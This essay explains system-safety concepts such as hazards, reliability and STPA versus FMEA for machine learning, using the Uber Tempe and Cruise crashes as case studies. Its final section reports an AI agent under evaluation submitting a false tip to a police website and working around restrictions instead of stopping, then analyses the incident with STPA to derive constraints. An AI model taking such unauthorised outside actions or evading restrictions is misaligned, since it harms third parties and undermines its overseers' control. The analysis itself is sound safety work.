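# System Safety and Machine Learning: Methods, Limits of Formalisation, and Disputes over What Safety Means

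## The basic ideas of system safety and of machine learning

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents by analysing whole systems, including their operators and the organisations around those operators. It grew out of American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, where engineers using the standard safety techniques of the day missed problems at the interfaces between components until those problems caused losses. Investigators traced a large share of the early aerospace accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, and above all from her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

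Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers now build it into cars, aircraft and medical equipment, and public agencies have used it to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Two claims from system safety apply to these uses. The first is that safety depends on context and value judgements, so nobody can certify a component as safe without knowing where it will work and what its users want to avoid. The second is that safety is hard to express mathematically. An automatic sliding door can illustrate both claims.

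### Losses, hazards and risk

Leveson's analysis of a door would begin with the people around it. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system have decided they must avoid. Leveson counts death, injury, property damage, pollution and failed missions as losses. For a spacecraft meant to study an icy moon, the designers' list of losses included contaminating the moon with organisms from Earth and failing to collect scientific data. For a door in an office building, the losses might be that the door injures someone or traps someone in a fire.

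A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A sliding door closing while someone stands in the doorway is a hazard, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is standing there and how fast they move. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from the two main international bodies for technical standards, defines a hazard more loosely as any "potential source of harm". Leveson objects to such broad definitions because they include states the system needs to do its job. A sliding door, for instance, has to move. Her own example is air traffic control, where the hazard is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation, because a designer can do something about that but not about aircraft being in the sky.

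The hazards of a door depend on where it is used. In a building, a door should open whenever anyone wants it to, because there may be a fire. If a train door did the same, a passenger could fall onto the track. Train doors must therefore stay shut between stations, but they must also open anywhere for an evacuation. Leveson's worked example reconciles these demands with a safety constraint, which is a limit on the system's behaviour. The doors may open away from a platform only in an emergency, and only once the train has stopped.

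No tool produces the list of hazards automatically. Leveson writes that finding them takes expertise in the field and subjective evaluation, and that there is no right or wrong set, only the set that the stakeholders agree to avoid. (Her method STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, takes over once the list exists and looks for the ways each hazard could arise.)

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC guide, the probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether people can get out of the way. A door that closes slightly too fast is a small risk in a warehouse and a larger one in a nursing home. Acceptable risk is the level of remaining risk that someone with authority has judged tolerable. A shop owner might accept an occasional bumped shoulder but not a broken wrist.

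### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Suppose the specification says that a door closes five seconds after it opens. A door that does so every time for ten years is perfectly reliable, even if it is unsafe because it closes on people in the doorway.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who has applied Leveson's work to AI, draws seven lessons from her book in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The first is Leveson's conclusion that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

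The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows why reliability is not sufficient for safety. The lander's descent engines had to stop as soon as it touched the ground, which sensors on its legs were meant to detect. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not account for it. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 metres up. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Better legs or better-tested software would not have prevented the loss, because the error was in the requirements.

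Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas before the pressure gets that high makes the system safe even with thinner, less reliable walls. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook, borrows this example from Leveson to argue that engineers can also build safe systems from unreliable parts, including machine-learning models. The valve still has to open, so under this argument reliability matters most in the few parts that keep a failure from causing a loss.

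One counterexample to each half is enough to establish the claim logically, but these counterexamples don't show how common such cases are. In a later paper, *Safety-III*, Leveson goes further and asserts that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability. That is an empirical claim, and she gives no figures for it.

### Safety as an emergent property and a control problem

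An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but Leveson holds that its safety is undefined until someone specifies the plant it is in. In her example, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. She concedes in a footnote that the contrast is slightly oversimplified, since heat or magnetic interference can also affect a component's reliability. But engineers can specify those conditions and test an isolated component under them.

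Emergent properties arise from the interaction of parts, and nobody can identify them by examining any single part. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved with the cars' engines off, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, which then blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

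If losses come from interactions between parts, improving the parts one at a time will not prevent those losses, and something has to keep the interactions within limits. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. She defines a controller as anything that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it, such as a circuit, a train guard, a manager or a government regulator. Controllers form a hierarchy, called the control structure, in which each level sets constraints on the level below. An accident means that this structure failed to enforce a constraint, and the investigator's task is to find out why.

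Control theory sets four conditions that any controller must meet. For the circuit that runs a train door they look like this:

1. A goal. The doors stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform or there is an emergency, and they never close on a person.
2. A means of acting. The circuit has a motor and a lock.
3. A means of observing. It receives a speed signal, a position signal and the output of a sensor in the doorway.
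4. A model of the process. It holds some representation of the current state ("stopped, aligned, doorway clear") and of what the motor will do to that state.

Leveson gives the fourth condition special weight because many accidents happen when the controller's model doesn't match the real process. The Mars lander's software, for example, had a model in which the craft was already on the ground. In another of her cases, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its mooring at Zeebrugge and capsized because the captain believed that the car-deck doors were shut. The first officer normally stayed on deck to see them close, but had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, as was common practice. The captain had the right goal and the power to act on it, but lacked an observation that would have corrected his model. Dobbe adds that in systems that contain AI, a person who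 relies on an automated component needs a model of how that component behaves, as well as a model of the process it helps to control.

### How engineers make a machine-learning component

A camera and a model that judges whether the way is clear could replace the sensor in the doorway. In supervised learning, a common way to build such a model, engineers collect many pictures and label each one "clear" or "blocked". The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs the pictures through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, and adds up the errors in a "loss function" (unrelated to losses in Leveson's sense). It then changes the parameters slightly so that the total falls, and repeats the process. Before training for a particular task, many recent models go through pre-training, in which they learn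 from huge unlabelled collections by predicting the next word of a text or a missing piece of an image.

Training produces a statistical model and rarely brings its error to zero. Even zero error on the training pictures would not guarantee correct answers on new ones. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of American engineers and computer scientists, notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas safety standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of pictures and the other a failure rate for equipment, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and concludes that designers must plan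 for components whose perception is often uncertain.

Specifying what the component should do is also difficult. An engineer could specify the old sensor's behaviour in one sentence: if something interrupts the beam, reopen the door. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a person in a doorway looks like, so the labelled pictures in the training data serve as the specification. As the National Academies committee points out, this specification is always incomplete, because no one can photograph every combination of person, clothing, luggage and light. Engineers have to assume that the model will interpolate sensibly between the examples.

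One machine learning system that seemed able to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the bear pictures, and nothing in the data ruled this out. The example complicates the idea of reliability, which engineers define relative to a specification. If the specification does not cover a situation, Leveson's definitions imply that a component cannot be said to have failed in it, however badly it behaves.

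Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, or in the committee's phrase whether "the system is built correctly". Validation checks whether the engineers built the right system, one that serves its purpose where people will use it. Testing that the door reopens when something breaks the beam is verification, while watching whether children and wheelchair users get through it unharmed is validation. The Mars lander's software met its requirements, so it would have passed verification, and only validation could have caught the error.

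With a learned component, verification itself becomes hard. Mathematicians can state some properties exactly. One is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the output alone. If *f* is the model, *d* a measure of the distance between two inputs and ε a small number, then for all inputs *x* and *x′*:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

The textbook chapter notes that no useful model satisfies this everywhere, since any model that sorts pictures into two groups has a boundary between them, with inputs close to it on either side. Engineers can check the property around one picture at a time, though this takes considerable computation. They still have to choose *d*, which means deciding whether the model should be robust against changes such as blur, rain or a tilted camera. The National Academies committee found that formal methods for large networks cover only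 narrow classes of change, so verification has to fall back on testing.

Tests are informative only about conditions like those in the test. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Distribution shift is their term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and the committee distinguishes three causes. First, the training data may not cover part of the domain, as when a model learns to recognise stop signs from clear photographs and then encounters them in harsh weather. Second, the engineers may have trained the model on simulations, which never quite match reality. Third, the mix of cases may change. Training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so a model for reading medical scans that learned from a university hospital's patients can do worse at a hospital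 that treats mostly veterans, where cases that were rare in the training data are more common. The door's camera would have the same problem if it had been trained in an office lobby and then used at a ski resort. Ideally the system would detect that it had left its domain and stop, but the component that detects this may itself be learned and make errors.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

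If a component will sometimes be wrong, someone must decide how often is too often, and the standard definition of safety calls for the same kind of judgement. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The 2014 edition, which ISO/IEC confirmed in July 2025, changed this to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Under both definitions, something can be safe and still carry some risk. Both editions advise standards writers to avoid the word "safe" where possible, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

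The procedure in the 1999 guide is to identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate the risk from each. The next step is to "judge if the risk is tolerable" and, if it is not, reduce it until it is. Much of the earlier work can rely on measurement, but a person or a body has to decide whether a risk is tolerable. The guide suggests comparison with similar products, which is useful for doors but less so for a machine that has no predecessor.

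The sources only briefly address who should judge whether a risk is acceptable. The ISO/IEC guide refers to "the current values of society". Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage in the IEC's online vocabulary, leaves intolerable risk to be defined case by case. The National Academies committee calls for a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. It observes that the answer changes with time and setting, since the Wright brothers accepted risks in the air that no airline passenger would accept now. Leveson's recent definition plays down probability because she doubts the numbers analysts produce for complex systems. It still uses the word "unacceptable", describing safety as freedom from unacceptable losses as the stakeholders identify them.

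Developers often defend such a judgement in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In AI, people also dispute which harms "safety" should cover. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call questions of this sort trans-scientific, a term they take from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. Engineers can estimate how many people a door will injure in a year and what it would cost to halve the number. On this view, how many injuries are acceptable is a moral and political question that the engineers' estimates can inform but not settle.

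## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

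The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Much of what went wrong was behaviour that Uber's engineers had designed, so the crash is a good test of Leveson's claim that accidents can happen while the parts work as specified.

### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally continue along it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. The NTSB's reconstruction shows that this affected the path predicted for Herzberg.

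| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
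| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

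The software could not calculate speed from a single position, so after most changes in Herzberg's classification it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted slightly longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, it was not programmed to anticipate crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate such a path from consistent tracking.

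Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

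The late recognition probably mattered more than the one-second delay. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have cut the speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. The car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

The Volvo also had a factory system that warned the driver and braked for pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the function only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed before the crash. But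 Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

Vasquez was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

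Marc Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, disputes a similar conclusion by the Tempe police, arguing that they wrongly applied reaction times for ordinary drivers to people who supervise self-driving cars. His objection also makes the NTSB's estimate somewhat less certain, because a supervisor must both notice the pedestrian and realise that the car is not going to brake. Even so, Vasquez was looking away for most of the available time.

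### Three accident models

A chain-of-events model treats an accident like a row of falling dominoes, where removing any one would have stopped the rest. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues trace the domino image to 1931 and associate such models with a search for one root cause and someone to blame. In Tempe, the chain runs from Herzberg stepping into the road, through the software misidentifying her and the late braking, to Vasquez looking up too late. The NTSB named one link as the "probable cause", Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed the rest as contributing factors.

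Under this model, the way to prevent another crash is to repair or remove links in the chain. Uber could enforce its phone ban and make its software account for jaywalkers. The city could make the road harder to cross, and it did replace a brick path on the median with rocks. Uber also re-ran the crash in simulation with later software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. These repairs are useful against similar crashes, but an investigator who follows the chain has little reason to ask why one distracted employee was the last protection left.

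The "Swiss cheese" model, developed by the psychologist James Reason, represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. In the Tempe crash, the slices were Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking, the operator, a second operator and the supervisors who could check video from inside the car. Uber had removed the second operator about five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

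The resulting recommendation is to restore the missing layers of protection and add more. Uber largely did this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It kept Volvo's braking system switched on, put two people in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Much of the NTSB's analysis takes the same approach, referring repeatedly to "layers of safety redundancy".

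The model is weaker at explaining why the holes lined up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws wider lessons for AI from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that the model assumes failures are random. In Tempe they were connected. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking and suppressed its own, relying on the operator to compensate in both cases. It then gave her the second person's job of logging unusual events, which sometimes required her to look away from the road. Each decision made Uber more dependent on the operator's attention, which supervisors seldom checked.

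Leveson's systems model starts from those decisions. The hazard is a car heading for a person with no controller that will brake in time. Leveson holds that there is "no such thing as a root cause", so the investigator uses her four conditions for a controller to help find gaps in the control structure. The software could brake, but its model of the road did not include jaywalkers. The operator could also brake, but she received no alert that the software had detected an emergency and was leaving the braking to her. Leveson's model would lead to many of the same repairs as the other two, plus a rule that nobody at Uber may remove a protection until someone with authority has examined what else depends on it.

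### The missing constraints, level by level

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and never use a phone, but it had no constraint to ensure that prolonged inattention would be noticed. An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez, the operator, but nobody was watching in real time, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect its failures less well when failures are rare, so making the software more reliable could make operators worse at catching its remaining failures.

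The engineering team lacked a constraint requiring the car to keep tracking anything that moved towards its lane, however the software classified it. Uber later changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The team also needed a rule that the car must brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber later added this rule and removed the one-second delay.

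Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. Uber described the switch to one operator as an operational decision that let it run more cars. Nobody independent of the testing programme had to approve it. The missing constraint was an independent assessment of such changes. The company set up a separate safety department after the crash.

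Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside under little more than ordinary traffic law. It did not require them to apply for permission or to explain how they would keep operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require both and have experts review the plans before granting permission. By November 2019 the state had suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules for anyone else.

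The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, while states regulate drivers. A test car driven partly by software and partly by a person does not fit this division well. In 2019 NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving. It invited developers to file safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Sixteen developers had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require the assessments and judge whether each plan contained adequate safeguards.

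### The conviction and the "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors brought criminal charges only at the lowest of these levels. In 2019 they said that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea agreement would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanor if she met the conditions of her probation.

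Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, set out who contributed to the crash and who was held liable. They identify four failings at Uber that helped cause it: weak monitoring of operators, poor risk analysis, the deactivated braking and the lack of a safety culture. They note that no court tested the company's liability for any of these. They regard Uber's out-of-court settlement with Herzberg's family as a missed opportunity to clarify the law.

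The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Dobbe cites Elish's work to warn that rules requiring human oversight of AI can have the same effect. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink".

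One could argue that Vasquez, the car's operator, neglected her duties. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians and the phone policy. She had a working brake pedal and a clear view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Uber also enforced its phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine.

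This reply is right about Vasquez's responsibility. Elish's idea fits best where the operator could do little, and Vasquez could have done a lot by putting the phone away. The NTSB calls her long glance earlier in the trip deliberate. It also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes with a system that rarely fails, and both findings can be true. But the 18 earlier cases show that Uber knew operators were using phones, and it still rarely checked the videos, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Vasquez's conviction may have been fair but insufficient as a response to the crash.

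Ryan and colleagues face a related difficulty in assigning moral responsibility within Uber. They hesitate to blame the company for its inadequate risk analysis because its staff worked under heavy pressure and may not have acted voluntarily. But if external pressure can excuse the staff, then the tedium of watching a car drive itself must also reduce Vasquez's responsibility to some degree.

### Does the systems model explain more?

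The systems model explains why several protections were missing on the same night, which the other models leave as a coincidence. It also directs attention to people who could have changed more than one of those protections. These are real advantages, but the model may explain too much. If every accident is by definition a failure of control, no accident can count against the theory. An analyst who knows the outcome can always name a constraint that would have prevented it and someone higher up who failed to impose it. Dobbe warns of hindsight bias in judgements of operators, and the same bias can affect judgements of managers and regulators.

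A fairer test is whether the people at each level could have recognised the hazard beforehand and had the means to reduce it. Uber's engineers and managers easily meet this test. The company trained its operators with dummies that simulated jaywalkers, operators said they routinely encountered real ones, and Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. The software nevertheless did not account for jaywalking. Uber already had a braking system that could detect pedestrians, and it fixed the radar conflict after the crash, so it could overcome the technical obstacle.

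The case against the state and federal governments is less certain. Both had the power to demand a safety plan, but nobody can know whether Uber's plan would have disclosed these weaknesses or whether an official would have spotted them. The NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study had measured whether state testing rules make testing safer. Comparing many companies, some with these safeguards and some without, would provide stronger evidence than a single crash can.

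Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash. Only two covered every level from equipment to government policy: CAST, Leveson's method for accident investigation, and AcciMap, which maps contributing factors across those levels. They preferred AcciMap overall but noted that it has no built-in scheme for classifying causes, so different analysts may not agree. Their ranking also has weaknesses, since two of their sets of criteria come from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, and the practical ratings rest on their own judgement. The study supports looking at all levels, but it is weak evidence for any one method of doing so.

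### Safety-II and Leveson's answer

All three models begin with something that went wrong. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, thinks this is a mistake. He calls the usual approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. In his alternative, Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right. He argues that because accidents are rare and people succeed by adapting to conditions, investigators should first understand how work normally succeeds. In Tempe, investigators would study the thousands of uneventful trips, including how operators noticed jaywalkers and when they decided to take over.

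Leveson answers in *Safety-III*, her name for the systems approach, that "going right" is too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can go right in the sense of meeting its daily quota while it pollutes its surroundings, so more success of one kind need not mean fewer accidents. She also rejects Hollnagel's claim that existing practice is mainly reactive, since engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. Her most serious objection is that success makes people overconfident. When nothing bad happens, they believe the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

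The Tempe crash supports that last objection. Vasquez's 73 completed trips did not show that looking away was safe, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. A count of successful trips would have looked excellent the day before the crash. But Hollnagel's advice to study ordinary work is also useful here. If supervisors had regularly watched videos of uneventful trips, they could have seen operators using phones before anyone was hurt. Leveson's approach also includes learning from audits of how a system performs, so the two disagree less on this point than one would expect from their labels. Her approach adds a reason to watch for particular behaviour, because an analyst who has identified the hazard knows that an operator looking away matters even on a trip that ends safely.

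### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. As it did so, it dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

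As in Tempe, the software made a wrong classification and then applied a rule that was sensible in other circumstances. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety measure, but Cruise's engineers had not ensured that the car would stay put when a person might be underneath it, as most human drivers would without being told.

Unlike the Uber car, the Cruise car had no operator who could be blamed, so attention went straight to the company, whose chief executive resigned the following month. California also required the kind of permit that the NTSB had urged Arizona to adopt, and Cruise had one. The permit did not prevent the crash, which weakens any simple claim that Arizona's lack of one caused Herzberg's death. But it let California respond quickly by suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. State officials, who depended on Cruise to tell them what its cars had done,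 accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account to them.

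## Hazard analysis tried on machine-learning systems

Investigators identified the constraints missing in Tempe after Elaine Herzberg had died. In hazard analysis, analysts look for such gaps before anyone gets hurt, by working through a design on paper and asking how it could lead to a loss. Researchers have tried two methods in particular on machine learning: Leveson's STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older technique that engineers have used on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants.

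### How STPA and FMEA work

STPA has four steps, which analysts repeat as the design becomes more detailed:

1. Agree on the losses to avoid, and list the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, work out why a controller might give it, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

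The third step relies on four standard questions. For the brakes of Uber's test car, an analyst would ask what happens if the software

- does not brake (a person is in the lane);
- brakes when it should not (the road is clear and a lorry is close behind);
- brakes at the wrong time or in the wrong order (a second too late);
- stops braking too soon or brakes for too long (it releases the brakes while the person is still in front of the car).

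Uber's engineers had worried about the second case, so they made the software wait one second. The delay protected the lorry but endangered the pedestrian. An analyst who has to fill in all four answers side by side is more likely to notice this kind of trade-off.

FMEA starts from the parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it as a sequence in which analysts list what each component or step is supposed to do, then how it could fail, then the effect, the cause and the means of detection. They score severity (*S*), likelihood of occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*) from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

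RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The failures with the highest numbers get attention first. Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely. It usually runs the other way, with 10 for a failure that nobody would notice, because otherwise better detection would raise a failure's number.

Suppose an analyst gives a car tyre's slow leak a severity of 4, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 5, which multiply to 120. A blowout with scores of 10, 2 and 6 also comes to 120, although few drivers would call the two equally bad. The scores only rank each factor, so multiplying them can hide the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare death. STPA avoids this by leaving out probabilities altogether, but it then gives a manager with 200 unsafe commands to deal with no help in deciding where to start.

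The larger difference between FMEA and STPA concerns accidents in which no component fails. An FMEA of the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors would look for ways the sensors could fail, and they did not fail. An experienced analyst might still have listed "false signal when the legs unfold", so FMEA does not rule out finding such problems, but it does not direct analysts to look for them. In STPA's third step, analysts must consider when stopping the engines would be dangerous.

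### An AI agent with live internet access

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, as well as produce text. Developers test agents before release, and some of those tests have used the real internet.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the submission until Anthropic contacted them, and they later found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

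CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that this happened on 7 October, which was 81 days after the submission. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself took about two months to spot it.

On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites when the model should not have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and ranks them well below the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked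 around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task.

The following STPA is an illustration based on these published facts. Anthropic did not carry it out, and the control structure is a guess at how a company would typically organise such a test.

The analysts might agree on three losses: an innocent person comes under suspicion or detectives waste time on a false lead; an outside organisation loses data, money or working hours; and the company releases a model without having learned how it behaves online. Without the third, not testing the model would be the safest option. A team of engineers might well stop at these three, but the police statement after the incident mentioned "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A victim's sister would probably want to add a fourth, the distress of a false hope. The method has no way of adding that loss unless someone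 taking part in the analysis thinks of her.

**Hazards.** Leveson wants hazards that the designer can do something about. "A false tip reaches a detective" is a poor choice, because it depends on a spam filter that the company does not run. Better ones are:

- the agent is able to send information to an organisation that has not agreed to the test;
- the agent is using data or functions that their owner has not opened to it;
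- the agent has acted on an outside system, and nobody who could correct the effects knows about it;
- the test differs so much from ordinary use that its results are misleading.

**Control structure.** Four controllers are enough for a first draft.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Sets the rules for tests; can suspend all of them | Reports from the evaluation team; complaints from outside |
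| Evaluation team | Writes tasks, grants internet access, stops runs, informs site owners | Logs of what the agent did |
| Agent | Opens pages, fills in forms, submits them | The text of each page |
| Website owner | Accepts, filters or forwards a submission | The contents of the form |

**Unsafe control actions and constraints.** The four questions applied to the agent and the evaluation team give, among others, these results:

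| Command | When it is unsafe | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits a form | Given when harmful: the site is live and its owner has not agreed | The browser software blocks submissions except to practice sites and consenting owners |
| Agent submits a form | Wrong order: it submits before a required check | The submission cannot leave the company until a person has approved it |
| Agent requests data | Applied too long: it keeps trying after a refusal | A refusal ends that line of action, and the software records it |
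| Team grants internet access | Given when harmful: the task picks live pages at random | Random selection draws only on stored copies of pages |
| Team stops a run | Not given: the agent has made an outside submission and continues | Any unapproved submission halts the run automatically |
| Team informs the site owner | Wrong time: the message arrives weeks later | The team reviews outgoing actions daily and informs owners within a fixed period |
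| Team reviews logs | Stopped too soon: it reads a sample and misses the run | Software checks every run for outgoing submissions |

The first row describes the Philadelphia tip. The third row corresponds to persistence, which fits a category Leveson devised for continuous commands such as braking.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to identify why these things would happen. One possibility is that the agent's model of its situation was wrong. Its instructions required example tasks, and the page offered a form for tips, with no notice that people would read them. If so, the agent lacked a crucial observation, as did the captain at Zeebrugge. Other explanations are possible, and the behaviour alone is not enough to establish which is correct. The constraint in the first row works under all of them because it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

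Another scenario concerns the delay. The spam filter kept the tip away from detectives, as intended, so an FMEA of the filter would have recorded a success. But the filter also removed the most likely source of an early complaint, because police who never saw the tip had no reason to ask where it came from. A safeguard at one level had cut a feedback path to another. That left only the company's own logs, which evidently nobody was checking promptly enough.

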